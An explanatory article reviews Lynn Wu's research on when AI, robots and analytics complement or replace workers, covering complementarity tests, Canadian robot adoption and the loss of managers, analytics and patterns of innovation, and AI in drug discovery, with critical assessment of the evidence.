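# Lynn Wu on when AI complements workers and when it replaces them

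## What it means for AI to complement or replace workers

Lynn Wu is an associate professor at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania who studies how firms change when they adopt new information technology. The Wharton School's faculty page, *Lynn Wu*, lists her main fields as AI and its effects on labor and innovation, digital platforms, and antitrust. She earned her doctorate at MIT in 2011 under the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and spent 2023–24 as an academic fellow in the antitrust division of the US Department of Justice. She argues that the same technology can raise demand for some workers and reduce it for others, depending on their skills, how their firm organizes the work, and what kind of work it is. Her studies found that Canadian firms that bought robots employed more people in total but fewer managers. They also found that data analytics helped firms that combine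 existing technologies more than firms seeking entirely new ones, and that the gains from AI in drug discovery came mainly from employees who knew both fields.

### Complements and substitutes

A complement is an input that makes another input more valuable when a firm uses the two together. A substitute does the work of another input and so lowers the need for it. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on how firms are organized, uses a general definition from the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in which two things are complementary if doing more of one raises the return from doing more of the other. The Hamilton Project's *Building pro-worker AI* (2026) applies much the same idea to people, defining "pro-worker" technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable.

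The definition turns into a test that a researcher can run. Take two practices, A and B, that a firm either has or lacks. Write F(1,1) for the firm's output when it has both, F(1,0) when it has only A, F(0,1) when it has only B, and F(0,0) when it has neither. A and B are complements if

F(1,1) − F(0,1) > F(1,0) − F(0,0)

The left side is what A adds at a firm that already has B, and the right side is what A adds at a firm without B. If the inequality is reversed, A and B are substitutes.

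Here are two cases with invented numbers. In the first, A is software that records what each salesperson sells and B is a bonus tied to sales. In the second, A is software that checks invoices for errors and B is a clerk who does the same.

| Output (invented) | Neither | A only | B only | Both | A adds without B | A adds with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales software and bonus | 100 | 102 | 103 | 112 | 2 | 9 |
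| Invoice software and clerk | 100 | 110 | 110 | 112 | 10 | 2 |

The sales software is nearly useless until the firm ties a bonus to its records, so the software and the bonus are complements. The invoice software and the clerk mostly catch the same errors, so they are substitutes, even though output is highest when the firm has both. Once the firm has the software, the clerk adds 2 instead of 10, and a firm that pays the clerk more than 2 will be tempted to let the clerk go.

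The test is also symmetric. Lokshin, Carree and Belderbos (2007), in *Testing for complementarity and substitutability in the case of multiple practices*, rearrange it so that the result with both practices plus the result with neither must exceed the sum of the results with each practice alone. For the sales software, 112 + 100 = 212 exceeds 102 + 103 = 205. Swapping the two practices doesn't change these sums, so if the software makes the bonus worth more, the bonus makes the software worth more by the same amount.

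### Jobs as bundles of tasks

A job consists of many tasks, and a machine may be a substitute for one of them and a complement to another. This makes it hard to apply the inequality with "AI" as A and "the worker" as B. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026) also distinguishes tasks from jobs, predicting that AI will take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

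Suppose an insurance adjuster spends one hour reading the file on each claim and one hour negotiating with the claimant (the figures are again invented). In a 40-hour week, the adjuster closes 20 claims. If software takes over the reading, the adjuster can negotiate all week and close 40. An hour of the adjuster's time used to close half a claim and now closes a whole one, so it is worth more to the firm, even though software does half of the old job. Negotiating became more valuable because each claim needs both tasks and reading now costs the firm less.

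The effect on workers depends on which task the software takes over. If it had learned to negotiate and left the reading to people, a worker would still have closed a whole claim in an hour, but anyone who could read a file could have done the job. Experienced negotiators would have lost the advantage they were paid for. Wu's thesis gives so much weight to skills partly because the same time savings can leave a worker with either the part of the job that few people can do or the easy part.

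### Three routes from a technology to a firm's headcount

None of this settles how many adjusters the firm employs. A new technology affects that number in three ways, not all in the same direction.

Suppose the firm handles 1,000 claims a week and needed 50 adjusters before it had the software. The first route is displacement. If adjusters no longer have to do the reading and nothing else changes, 25 of them can do the work.

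The second route is through the tasks that remain. If the software lays out the disputed points in each file, a longer negotiation may save the firm more than it costs, so the firm may spend 72 minutes on each claim instead of 60 and need 30 adjusters. This is complementarity, because the software makes the firm want more negotiating per claim, but it restores only five of the 25 lost positions.

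The third is the scale effect, the extra hiring that follows when a more productive firm sells and produces more. Each claim now costs less to handle. If the firm uses some of the saving to lower its prices and its business doubles to 2,000 claims a week, it needs 60 adjusters, ten more than it had at the start.

The firm bought software that does half of an adjuster's job, and it ended up with more adjusters. The larger payroll alone does not show that the software complements adjusters, because the firm would also have reached 60 adjusters by growing to 2,400 claims with no change in the time spent on each one.

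The payroll also doesn't show where the new business came from. Suppose the additional 1,000 claims came from a rival that never bought the software, also had 50 adjusters, and closed after losing the claims. The two firms together employed 100 people before and employ 60 now, for the same 2,000 claims. Employment rose by a fifth at the adopter, the firm that bought the technology, but fell by two fifths across both firms. Any study that compares adopters with non-adopters has to account for this, because the losses at the non-adopters can make the adopters look better by comparison. If lower prices had instead drawn in customers who previously bought no insurance, the adopter's 10 additional jobs would have been a net gain.

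### The first test: software, pay and measurement

Wu's first published test of complementarity predated the current wave of AI and concerned the software that firms use to manage their staff. The idea was already familiar in the economics of computing. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, had found in firm-level data that computers, reorganized workplaces and new products complement one another, and they were interested in how this combination shifts demand toward skilled labor.

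In *Three-Way Complementarities*, Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu (2012) looked at a narrower set of practices: human capital management software, performance pay and human resource analytics. The software helps a firm track and manage how its employees perform. Human resource analytics is the practice of measuring employees' work and using the results to manage them.

Their theory is a principal–agent model, economists' standard way to describe an employer who cannot directly see how hard an employee works and has to reward something measurable instead. A bonus based on a poor measure rewards luck, and a good measure that doesn't affect pay gives employees no reason to work differently. Software that collects the figures is of little use to a firm that neither studies them nor bases pay on them. Performance pay, good measurement and the software should therefore each be worth more when the other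 two are in place.

To check this, the authors combined 11 years of data on which firms adopted the software with a detailed survey of pay and analytics practices, for 189 firms. Aral writes in *Complementary HR and HCM Practices Drive Productivity Better* that firms bought the software between 1995 and 2006.

The study looked for complements in the two usual ways. The first was to see whether firms adopt the practices together, as sensible managers would if the practices reinforce each other. Adoption of the software was greatest at firms that already had performance pay and analytics. This evidence is only suggestive. Lokshin and colleagues point out that an unobserved third factor can make firms adopt two practices together, and that managers may not know which combinations work. The second, more direct way was to relate the practices to productivity. Aral and colleagues found a large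 productivity premium where the software was part of the full system and less benefit where a firm had adopted it in isolation.

NYU Stern's *New Research Offers 3-Part Solution to Increase Worker Productivity*, a press release from the business school where Aral then taught, reports that firms with the software were 6 percent more productive and firms with all three practices were 16 percent more productive. It is slightly unclear which firms the 6 percent covers. The press release gives it for adoption of the software in general, while Aral's summary gives it for firms that adopted the software alone. If it is an average over all adopters, it includes some that had the whole system, and the software alone was probably worth less than 6 percent. An earlier conference version, *Testing Three-Way Complementarities* (Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu, 2009), reported "little" benefit from the software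 alone.

The two percentages are also not enough to pass the test set out above. Suppose that performance pay and analytics would have raised productivity by 10 percent without the software (an invented figure). The software would then add 6 points whether or not a firm had the other two, so there would be no complementarity. The evidence for complementarity is instead the finding that the three practices together produced disproportionately more than the pairwise combinations could account for.

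This is hard to estimate. Three yes-or-no practices make eight possible combinations. Any two count as complements only if the inequality holds at least weakly both with and without the third, and strictly in at least one of those cases. If the 189 firms were spread evenly, each combination would have about 24, but the spread will be uneven if firms tend to adopt the practices together. Lokshin and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 observations and three practices to see how often a proper test gets the answer right. The test succeeded 94 percent of the time when the model explained about 90 percent of the differences in performance, but only 63 percent of the time when it explained about 10 percent. They also showed why it was right to test all three practices at once. A study that checks only pairs leaves out the three-way term, which can bias every other estimate.

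### Are these just better-run firms?

Aral and colleagues use timing to address the objection that well-managed firms adopt all the fashionable practices and are more productive anyway. A firm may buy this kind of software years before it "goes live", when employees start to use it. Productivity rose significantly when the systems went live but did not rise when firms bought them. If productive firms were simply the ones with money to spend on software, their advantage should already have been visible at purchase. Aral and colleagues conclude that this helps to rule out reverse causality, the possibility that success led firms to adopt the software.

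The timing is good evidence, and it answers the simplest form of the objection. A firm that had always been well run would have been ahead before the launch as well as after it, so steady good management does not explain a jump on that date. But capable managers may get more out of any system they launch, and they may also be the ones who measure performance and pay for it. Their firms would then show a gain starting at launch, as in the data, but it would be due more to the managers than to the bonus scheme. More generally, Lokshin and colleagues say that a productivity test of this kind is reliable only if the model omits no important cause of good performance that is correlated with two or more of the practices.

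The researchers doubted that they had fully met that condition. According to a note in the NYU Stern release, they thought the estimated premiums were quite large and suspected that other practices, missing from their data, tended to accompany analytics and performance pay. They took this as a sign that the complements include more than the three practices they measured. That may be so, but it also means that a firm that copied only those three should not count on the 16 percent premium. Aral's summary for the business school overstates the evidence by presenting the combination as the confirmed factor behind the better performance.

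Performance pay can raise output by inducing existing staff to work harder or by attracting better people. In the 2009 version of the paper, Aral and colleagues separated these effects and found that the second entirely explained the complementarities. The abstract of the 2012 article does not mention this finding. If it holds, part of the premium has the same weakness as the insurance firm's growth, since a strong employee who moves to an adopter has usually left another firm. It would also mean that the software complements talented employees in particular, and not necessarily the rest. The study's outcome was productivity, which a firm can raise with a larger or smaller staff, so the result does not show how many people the 189 firms went on to employ.

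## What happened to workers and managers in Canadian firms that bought robots

Wu studied headcount with Jay Dixon, an economist at Statistics Canada, and Bryan Hong, a management professor. *The Robot Revolution* (Dixon, Hong and Wu, 2021) found that Canadian firms that invested in robots later employed more people in total but fewer managers and middle-skilled workers. Most of the earlier evidence covered whole industries or countries. Wu told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, that firms adopt robots, not industries or countries. A total for an industry cannot show which of its firms cut jobs.

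The coefficients below come from the open version of the study, Dixon (2020), *The Employment Consequences of Robots*. Statistics Canada credits only Dixon on that version, but it is the same research. The agency credits all three authors on its summary, *The Effect of Robots on Firm Performance and Employment* (2020), and the same pattern of results appears in the journal article's abstract.

### How the researchers found the robots

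Canada makes very little robot hardware, so firms there usually have to import robots. Canadian customs officials give industrial robots their own product code and record the importer's business number, which let the researchers link purchases to other data on the firm. They also looked up by hand the companies behind 95 percent of the import value. Members of robotics industry associations accounted for 58 percent of the total. Most of the rest came from sellers of similar robots or went to carmakers and other industries known to use many of them. The researchers then estimated each firm's stock of robot capital by adding up its purchases and assuming that a robot lasts 12 years.

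The figures on total employment come from a tax panel of 168,729 firms with at least ten employees, covering 2000 to 2015. Those on managers and skills come from a government survey of 3,981 workplaces between 2001 and 2006. Wu told Wharton vice dean Eric Bradlow, in an interview for Knowledge at Wharton, that the research covered about 20 years. The import records do cover that long, but her best-known findings rest on the six years of survey data, which end well before the current wave of AI.

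In simplified form, the main regression is

ln(employees) = β × ln(robot capital) + controls + firm effect + year effect

The firm effect controls for anything permanent about a firm, such as consistently good management, and the year effect controls for booms and recessions. β measures how a firm's employment changes as its own stock of robots changes.

Bradlow raised the concern that growing firms may buy robots and hire people for the same reason. To address this concern, the researchers repeated the analysis on a matched sample, which paired firms that adopted robots with non-adopters in the same industry, province and year that had similar capital, age and average pay. They also used an instrumental variable, which predicts robot purchases but should affect employment only through them. It combined the falling price of robots with the share of an industry's workers who, in 1995, held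 jobs that needed a lot of manual dexterity and little verbal ability. Falling prices gave industries with many such jobs more reason to buy robots, and a single firm could do little to change either the price or the share.

The instrument gave an estimate of 0.015 for total employment, the same as the matched sample. This is reassuring, although the estimate would also include the effect of any other machines for manual work that became cheaper at the same time. The researchers did not use the instrument for managers or skill groups, so those results depend on the firm effects and the matching.

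### More employees, fewer managers

| Group | β, all firms | β, matched sample | Change if robot capital doubles (matched) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 0.007 | 0.015 | +1.0% |
| Managers | −0.080 | −0.073 | −4.9% |
| All non-managers | 0.005 | 0.016 | +1.1% |
| Middle-skilled | −0.086 | −0.031 | −2.1% |
| Low-skilled | 0.061 | 0.021 | +1.5% |
| High-skilled | 0.016 | 0.018 | +1.3% |

The last column is calculated from the logarithmic relationship, in which doubling robot capital multiplies employment by 2^β. For managers, this is 2^(−0.073), or about 0.951.

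These are modest numbers, but a firm that starts with a few robots can double its stock many times. Going from $10,000 of robots to $1.28 million takes seven doublings, for which the matched coefficient predicts 30 percent fewer managers. In the survey's yearly averages, the number of managers at workplaces with robots fell further, by 47 percent between 2001 and 2006, compared with 5 percent at workplaces without them.

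Total employment at adopters was roughly flat in the five years before they bought robots and jumped in the year of the purchase. Five years later it was about 14 percent higher than in the year before the purchase, although Statistics Canada describes the rise as almost 20 percent. The flat period is evidence against the idea that adopters were already growing faster, but a large new order could still have led a firm to buy robots and hire people in the same year.

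The fall in managers is harder to explain that way, because a firm that is simply growing would normally need more of them. Wu gave Bradlow roughly this answer, and it's a good one. But a firm could have flattened its hierarchy for another reason while automating, and matching firms on size, age and pay would not detect that.

In the regressions with firm effects, the employment estimate was positive in all ten industry groups but too small to distinguish from zero in three, including the two largest groups. The results are therefore less uniform than Statistics Canada suggests when it reports that employment rose in every industry that used robots. The middle-skilled result also shrinks by almost two thirds in the matched sample, though it remains negative and statistically significant. Wu said in one interview that robots had "decimated" these workers, which is much too strong a word for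 a 2 percent fall per doubling.

Wu also defined the skill groups differently in that interview than the study does. The study classifies people by what their occupation requires: a high school diploma or less for low-skilled work, vocational or trades accreditation or an associate degree for middle-skilled work, and at least a bachelor's degree for high-skilled work. Wu described middle-skilled workers as people with high school or associate degrees plus some more advanced training, and low-skilled workers as people who barely finished high school. The study counts a high school graduate who packs boxes as low-skilled, a group that grew, but a listener could easily put the same person in the middle-skilled group, which shrank. The workers Dixon had in mind were technicians, machinists and others who follow complicated procedures to keep production quality high.

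### Why managers lose

The researchers argue that robots' work varies less than people's, so a firm that automates part of its production has less supervision to do. People get tired, make mistakes, and sometimes slack off or game a quota, and part of a manager's job is to watch for this. A robot that welds the same joint the same way all day needs less watching, and it can also produce records that a supervisor would otherwise have to compile.

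The people who remain also need a different kind of supervision. Low-skilled work is often standardized, so one supervisor can oversee more people, especially when software tracks their output. Hiring more engineers and other professionals could raise or lower the number of people each supervisor can oversee, because they need less checking but may want more advice and coaching, which takes time. Dixon treats this as an open question and relies on earlier research, which generally found that supervisors oversaw more people when technology changed the mix of skills.

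The survey supports part of this account. Managers at firms that invested in robots ended up supervising more people, though the increase was small, about a quarter of a person for each doubling of robot capital. The estimate compares the same managers over two years and excludes anyone promoted in between, so it does not simply reflect promotions. Firms with more robots also hired fewer managers and saw more of them leave. The survey did not measure how much time managers spent monitoring people or how much the quality of output varied, so the first step of the explanation is still an inference.

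Managers also lost authority. Decisions about training shifted down to non-managerial employees, and decisions about production technology shifted up to owners or corporate headquarters. Earlier research on information technology had generally found that it pushed decisions downward. The remaining managers made fewer decisions, which helps the researchers argue against the simpler explanation that firms were just cutting excess middle managers. If that were the case, the managers who stayed should have taken on more decisions.

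The researchers also considered whether firms bought robots to get rid of expensive managers. Robot investment had no clear relationship with the importance firms placed on cutting labor costs, but firms that invested in robots tended to give higher priority to product and service quality. This evidence is useful, but it relies on what firms told a government survey about their strategy. In the World Economic Forum's *How Does Using Robots in Manufacturing Impact Employment?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu says instead that firms adopt robots to reduce their costs. Firms may have both motives, since fewer defects also save money.

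Wu's account of the timing doesn't fit the published results very well. She told Bradlow that the number of managers dips slightly in the first year and falls sharply after two or three years, as the workforce changes. Dixon reports a substantial fall beginning in the first year of adoption. In the yearly averages, workplaces with robots had already lost 31 percent of their managers by 2002, and the decline was almost over by 2003. Those averages follow calendar years rather than years since purchase, so they can't establish how soon after a purchase the decline happens, but they give little support to a delayed sharp fall.

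### Robots as a measuring device

Dixon and colleagues also found that robot investment predicted better measurement of performance and more incentive pay based on individual results. To see the link, suppose two technicians together repair 60 devices on Monday and 50 on Tuesday. Their manager cannot tell who slowed down, and might reasonably pay them a team bonus. Then suppose a robot that repairs 30 devices every day replaces one technician. If the totals stay the same, the other technician must have repaired 30 on Monday and 20 on Tuesday, and the firm can base a bonus on that person's own work.

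This is the same logic as in Wu's earlier study, in which performance pay was worth more to firms that measured performance well. Here, measurement improves partly as a side effect of robots bought for another purpose. Better measurement also helps explain the loss of managers. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Robots Will Displace Managers*, Hong and Wu cite a McKinsey survey in which managers spent almost a third of their time managing people, and they argue that robots make it much quicker to compare individuals.

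Their main example comes from a repair facility at a large US electronics company, not from the Canadian data. *How Robots Can Enhance Performance Management for Humans*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes how the company brought in robots to assist its repair workers. The robots worked at a steady pace, made consistent errors and recorded their own performance, so managers could identify the variation that came from the workers. They found that many employees worked productively in the morning, slowed down in the afternoon and then rushed to meet their daily quota, making more mistakes in the rushed repairs. Managers had not known how common this was, and they reorganized the work once they saw it. Error rates then improved, and Wu later said they "dramatically improved".

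The example shows how the mechanism could work, but one facility can't show how often it does. Hong and Wu also call the result fairer to employees. It is fairer to someone whose effort used to be hidden in a team average, if the firm measures the right things. A technician who stops to help a colleague would look worse under the new system. Wu acknowledged to Bradlow that individual performance pay has many problems and that firms may not keep moving in this direction.

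### The tenfold return

Wu also told Bradlow that robots return ten times their "factor share", and that nine-tenths of that return comes from improving the process around them. An input's factor share is its fraction of a firm's total costs. In the textbook model, a firm keeps buying an input until the last dollar spent on it brings in one dollar. At that point, if robots make up 0.05 percent of costs, 1 percent more robots should raise output by 0.0005 percent.

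Dixon gives robots' share of costs as 0.05 percent. In the productivity appendix, 1 percent more robot capital goes with 0.007 percent more revenue when the regression includes firm effects, which is 14 times the textbook figure implied by that share. For a firm with $10 million in annual costs and revenue, robots would cost $5,000 a year, and another $50 of robots would bring in $700. An alternative method gives 16 times and a regression without firm effects gives 38 times, so all three estimates are above "ten times".

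The weak point in this estimate is the 0.05 percent figure, which Dixon mentions in passing without specifying whether it is an average over all firms or only over those with robots. Fewer than 2 percent of the firms can have had robots, since only 3,085 Canadian businesses imported them. If the average covers all firms, robots must account for a much larger share of costs at the firms that use them, and the tenfold return could shrink a great deal or disappear. Import values also leave out some of the costs of using robots. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) note in *Robots and Workers*, a Dutch study that also identified robots from trade data, that installation, programming and integration can cost far more than the import value suggests.

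The nine-to-one split comes from subtraction. One part is the return that textbook theory predicts, and Wu attributes the remainder to process improvement. But the regression contains no measure of process improvement. A test of her claim would check whether robots added more revenue at firms that had redesigned their work than at firms that had not, as in the test for complements described earlier. The changes in pay, measurement and authority suggest that redesign tends to accompany robots, but they don't show how much it contributed to the return. Some of the remainder could reflect better managers or the unrecorded cost of installation.

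### Whose workers lost their jobs?

Studies of whole industries and regions have found that robots reduce employment, even though the firms that adopt them hire more people. Wu says the losses occur at firms without robots, which lose customers to the adopters and have to lay people off. "Any employment loss in our data we found came from the non-adopting firms," she told Knowledge at Wharton.

The Canadian study did not measure this. Dixon raises it as a possibility to explain why data on individual firms are needed. The regressions relate a firm's employment to its own robots, and none of the reported ones include its competitors' robots. Non-adopters serve only as the comparison group, so the adopters' relative gain includes any losses at non-adopters. The job losses that the study does document, among managers and middle-skilled workers, were at the adopters.

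Testing Wu's explanation requires comparing firms whose competitors bought many robots with similar firms whose competitors bought few. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo did this in *Competing with Robots* (2020) for 55,390 French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. Only 598 bought robots, but those firms employed about a fifth of all manufacturing workers. Employment, measured in hours, grew by 10.9 percent more at firms that bought robots than at comparable firms. A 10-percentage-point increase in robot adoption by a firm's competitors was associated with a 2.5 percent fall in the firm's employment.

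When robot adoption in an industry rose by 20 points, growth at the adopting firms raised the industry's employment by 0.7 percent, but job losses at their competitors lowered it by 3.9 percent, for a net loss of 3.2 percent. Much of the adopters' extra business came from other firms, as it did for the insurer that grew while its rival closed.

The Dutch study found the same pattern. Hours worked rose by 4.3 percent at adopters, and they fell by 6 percent at non-adopters when competitors' robot use rose by one standard deviation. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen also followed individual workers. Even as adopters expanded, the pay of their blue-collar workers in routine jobs fell by about 2.3 percent relative to that of their colleagues after adoption.

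These results also help explain the US evidence. In a separate paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared local labor markets with more and less exposure to robots, so their results include both adopters and local competitors. They estimated that each robot eliminated 3.3 jobs nationally. Acemoglu told the World Economic Forum that the French and US findings only appear to conflict, because the French adopters were growing at their competitors' expense. Wu was probably right about where many of the losses fall, but the best evidence for this comes from other researchers' data.

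### What follows for a robot tax

Wu opposes a tax on robots, an idea she associates with Bill Gates, Bill de Blasio and Bernie Sanders. She told Knowledge at Wharton that taxing firms that adopt robots is exactly the wrong response if those firms are hiring and the firms without robots are laying people off.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because when a firm lays off workers after losing customers to a competitor with robots, the robots are still part of the cause. A tax that slowed their adoption would protect some of those jobs. If the French estimates are causal, preventing a 20-point rise in adoption in an industry would have prevented both the 0.7 percent gain at adopters and the 3.9 percent loss at their competitors, so a supporter of the tax could cite the same evidence as Wu.

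Her argument about foreign competition is stronger. She told Bradlow that if the United States held back from AI, other countries would go ahead, and the same reasoning applies to robots. A robot tax could keep a country's whole manufacturing sector from adopting them, and it would then lose business to factories abroad. A tax would also discourage the productivity gains that all three firm-level studies found. In France, adopters that exported lowered their prices, and customers who pay less for one product can spend more on others. The French estimate leaves out any jobs this creates in other industries. The US estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot is national, so it should include at least some of those jobs, and it still shows a net loss.

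## Which skills and which kinds of innovation gain from analytics and AI

Wu's research on robots examined how many people firms employ and in which jobs. In her research on analytics and AI, she mostly studies which firms become more productive or inventive with these tools, and whose skills contribute to those gains. The gains tend to be largest when a firm's work builds on its existing knowledge without merely repeating it.

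### How Wu measures skills and innovation

A firm's data analytics capability is its ability to draw useful conclusions from data. Company accounts don't record this, so Wu counts employees who have the skills. For *How Do Data Skills Affect Firm Productivity*, a 2015 conference paper, Wu and Hitt searched more than six million résumés. Their software matched the text to a list of skills, so "regression modeling" counted even if the person never wrote "analytics". They used the job histories to estimate how many such people each firm had employed every year since 1987. The group included financial analysts and customer service specialists as well as engineers, and its size was only weakly correlated with a firm's general IT skills (0.12). Résumés list the skills people say they have, but don't show whether their employers use those skills.

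Wu measures innovation with a survey and with patents. In the 2008 survey, senior managers at 331 large firms answered eight questions about improving processes and seven about innovation, such as how quickly the firm introduces new products. She and her co-authors sort patents by whether they open a new class of technology, combine existing classes in a new way (recombination), or reuse a known combination. They also separate what is new to the world from what is new only to the firm.

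### Process improvement

Wu and Hitt found that data skills and an emphasis on process improvement raised productivity together, but neither did so alone. At process-oriented firms, a one-standard-deviation increase in data skills was associated with 3.34 percent higher productivity. At innovation-oriented firms, the relationship was negative but only marginally statistically significant. Neither relationship appeared for general IT skills.

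They say this is because an existing process produces data every time it runs, while a product that doesn't exist yet has no customers to study. People describe what they want by comparing it with what they know, and Steve Jobs refused to do market research for the first iPad. Innovation also relies more on tacit knowledge, know-how that nobody has written down in a form a machine can use.

A productive firm can afford to hire more analysts, so the causation could run the other way. Wu and Hitt therefore used the data skills at the firms from which each company hires as an instrument. More analysts at those firms should make analysts cheaper to recruit without otherwise affecting the company's productivity. The estimate rose to about 4.5 percent but became less precise. The assumption that there is no other effect on productivity is doubtful, because recruits can bring other useful know-how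 from their old employers. Wu studied such spillovers with Jin and Hitt in *Are All Spillovers Created Equal?* (2018).

The survey has weaknesses too. It recorded each firm's practices once, in 2008, and Wu and Hitt applied the answers to productivity figures going back to 1987. They argue that such practices change slowly, but they may still have changed over 20 years. The answers to the innovation questions were also only weakly related to each other. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when the answers to a set of questions rise and fall together, was 0.71 for the process questions and only 0.48 for the innovation questions. The innovation scale is noisy enough that it could hide a real benefit.

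### New combinations of existing technologies

In *Data Analytics, Innovation, and Firm Productivity*, Wu, Hitt and Lou (2020) added patent data for more than 2,000 listed firms to the survey. They found that analytics was more common and more valuable at firms that improve processes or combine a diverse set of technologies than at firms that concentrate on entirely new technologies. Analytics also seemed less useful for combinations that draw on only a few fields, where there is less to search.

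In one example of such a combination, the software company Autodesk worked with drivers and engineers to put cheap sensors on a racing car, then used analytics to combine the readings with established principles of chassis design. Sensors and chassis design both existed already, but linking them was new. The resulting chassis was asymmetric because a racing car turns more often in one direction than the other.

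The example comes from a working version of *Data Analytics Supports Decentralized Innovation* (Wu, Lou and Hitt, 2019), a companion study of what kind of organization makes the most of analytics. The researchers built a network for each firm by linking employees who had shared a patent, then measured how widely the inventors were spread across separate groups. Google's inventors formed many small, loosely connected groups, while Apple's worked in a few tight clusters. Small groups know their own problems well but often don't know what other groups have found, and analytics can search across the groups.

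The working version covers 1,864 firms between 1988 and 2013. At firms one standard deviation more decentralized than average, each additional standard deviation of data skills was associated with 2.2 percent higher productivity. The benefit appeared only in combination with decentralization. The coefficient for analytics in general is 0.00002, with a standard error of 0.001, which is effectively zero, although the text describes the association with productivity as positive.

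The next table shows how this combination affected different kinds of patents, for the same increase in data skills at the same kind of firm.

| Kind of patent | Approximate change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Technology new to the world | 0.0% | No |
| Technology new to the firm | +2.9% | Yes |
| Combination new to the world | +4.0% | Yes |
| Combination new to the firm | +3.4% | Yes |
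| Combination already used elsewhere | +1.1% | No |
| Combination the firm had already used | +1.6% | No |

Wu and colleagues translate the 4 percent into about four more patents a year, because the average firm has about 100 patents of this kind. A few very prolific firms raise that average. The average of the logarithms better reflects a typical firm and corresponds to only three or four patents, so the typical gain would be a small fraction of one patent.

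The argument that there is no data to learn from is plausible, but the zero in the first row is also weak evidence for it. Patents that open a technology class new to the world are so rare that the average of the logged measure is only 0.02. A 4 percent increase, the effect found for new combinations, would raise that average by 0.0008. This is less than half the standard error of the estimate, so the study could not have detected it.

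To address reverse causation in the hiring of analysts, the researchers controlled for permanent differences between firms and again used an instrument based on the firms each company hires from, this time adding whether those firms had adopted large software systems. The productivity estimate was 2.7 percent, close to the original. These methods don't address reverse causation in how inventors are organized, which the researchers treat as fixed in the short run.

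They also separated the data skills of inventors from those of other employees. The two coefficients are almost identical, at 0.018, but the estimate for inventors is much less precise because the researchers could match few of them to résumés. They concluded that the other employees mattered more. The safer conclusion is that people who never appear on a patent can still help a firm produce one.

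Independent evidence supports this. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI and Productivity*, identified adopters by when they installed AI products and found that these firms later patented more than non-adopters. A larger share of adopters' new patents built on the firm's own technologies, but their patents also scored higher on originality. Originality in patent research usually means citing a wide range of fields, so the result is more consistent with diverse recombination than with entirely new technology.

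### Firms with new owners or new leaders

Firms tend to produce less valuable innovations after an initial public offering (IPO), when they first sell shares on a stock exchange. In *Innovation Strategy After IPO* (2025), Wu, Lou and Hitt found a smaller decline at firms that acquired AI analytics skills after their IPO than at similar firms that didn't. New combinations of existing technologies accounted for most of the difference, and the effect was larger when the researchers counted only machine learning skills.

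Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Analytics Spurs Innovation at Newly Public Firms* describes a sample of 1,471 firms between 1988 and 2013, of which 1,080 went public, with an extension to 2019. Analytics eased the pressure on newly listed firms to meet short-term financial targets and to disclose their plans. Managers who own a smaller share of the company also gain less from taking risks, and analytics did little about that because better information doesn't change who profits from using it.

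Comparing similar firms reduces the risk of reverse causation but can't remove it. A firm that hires machine learning specialists just after listing may already have decided to protect its research budget. Wu expects the pattern to continue with generative AI and told Knowledge at Wharton that large language models are "really about turbocharging combinations". This is a forecast, because even the extended data end before these models were widely used.

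*Artificial Intelligence, CEO Turnover, and Exploration Orientation in Firm Innovation*, by Lou, Ma and Wu, seems at first to contradict the pattern. It found that firms that had hired more people with AI skills were more successful at exploratory innovation after a change of chief executive. According to USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence Can Help New CEOs Drive Innovation*, these firms moved into adjacent and sometimes entirely new areas, especially when the new chief executive had a background in science or engineering.

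But an area can be new to a firm without being new to the world, and the patent study above also found gains for technology new to the firm. An earlier version of the research, *Artificial Intelligence, CEO Turnover, and Directional Change in Firm Innovation* (Lou, Ma and Wu, 2023), found the effect mainly in areas "modestly different from the past". It also noted that a new chief executive can direct money toward hiring people with AI skills. If so, some of the AI hiring may result from the change in strategy rather than cause it.

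### Drug discovery and people who know both fields

Pharmaceutical research offers a more concrete measure of novelty because chemists can compare a new compound's structure with those of existing drugs. In *AI on Drugs* (2021), Lou and Wu examined whether AI helped firms identify new drug–target pairs for preclinical studies, which come before any trial in people. A pair is a compound and the part of the body's chemistry it acts on, often a protein.

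AI helped most with drugs of medium chemical novelty and with those whose mechanism of action against the disease was already known. It helped less with "me-too" drugs, which are so similar to existing ones that there is little left to discover, and with entirely novel compounds, because models have little relevant data to learn from. It was also less useful for diseases that had no existing therapy.

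The gain came mainly from employees who combined AI skills with expertise in drug discovery, not from those with only AI skills. Lou and Wu explain that developing an AI tool takes repeated rounds of input from both fields. In an invented example, a model predicts that a group of compounds will bind to a protein. A machine learning specialist sees that the predictions are accurate on the test data, while a chemist sees that the compounds all come from a family that gives misleading results in a common laboratory test. Someone who knows both fields can recognize that the model has learned the test's flaw, then change the training data and try again. Two specialists could do the same, but each would first have to explain enough of their field for the other to see the problem.

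All the firms studied were in biopharmaceuticals, so even those whose AI staff knew no pharmacology presumably employed plenty of people who did. This suggests that employing both kinds of specialist isn't enough and someone has to connect them. It doesn't show that one person must have both skills, since a well-run team might achieve the same. People with both skills are also scarce, and may choose firms that already have promising research. The study counted drug candidates entering preclinical work, so it can't show whether AI led to drugs that helped patients.

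### Startups that make their own data

When AI performs poorly for lack of data, a firm can try to produce the data. One way is the lean startup method, in which a company releases a rough version of a product early, watches how customers respond and revises it. Wang and Wu (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations*, studied the method's use with AI at about 1,800 Chinese startups between 2011 and 2020. They measured the use of both by keywords in job advertisements, social media posts and news reports, and counted new products through software copyrights and trademarks.

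In one of their examples, the drinks company Genki Forest used AI to decide what kind of product to develop, then tested products to find out what people would buy. Its AI analysis of social media showed that young people were worried about sugar, so it tried out zero-sugar teas. The feedback led it to switch to sparkling water, which became its best seller.

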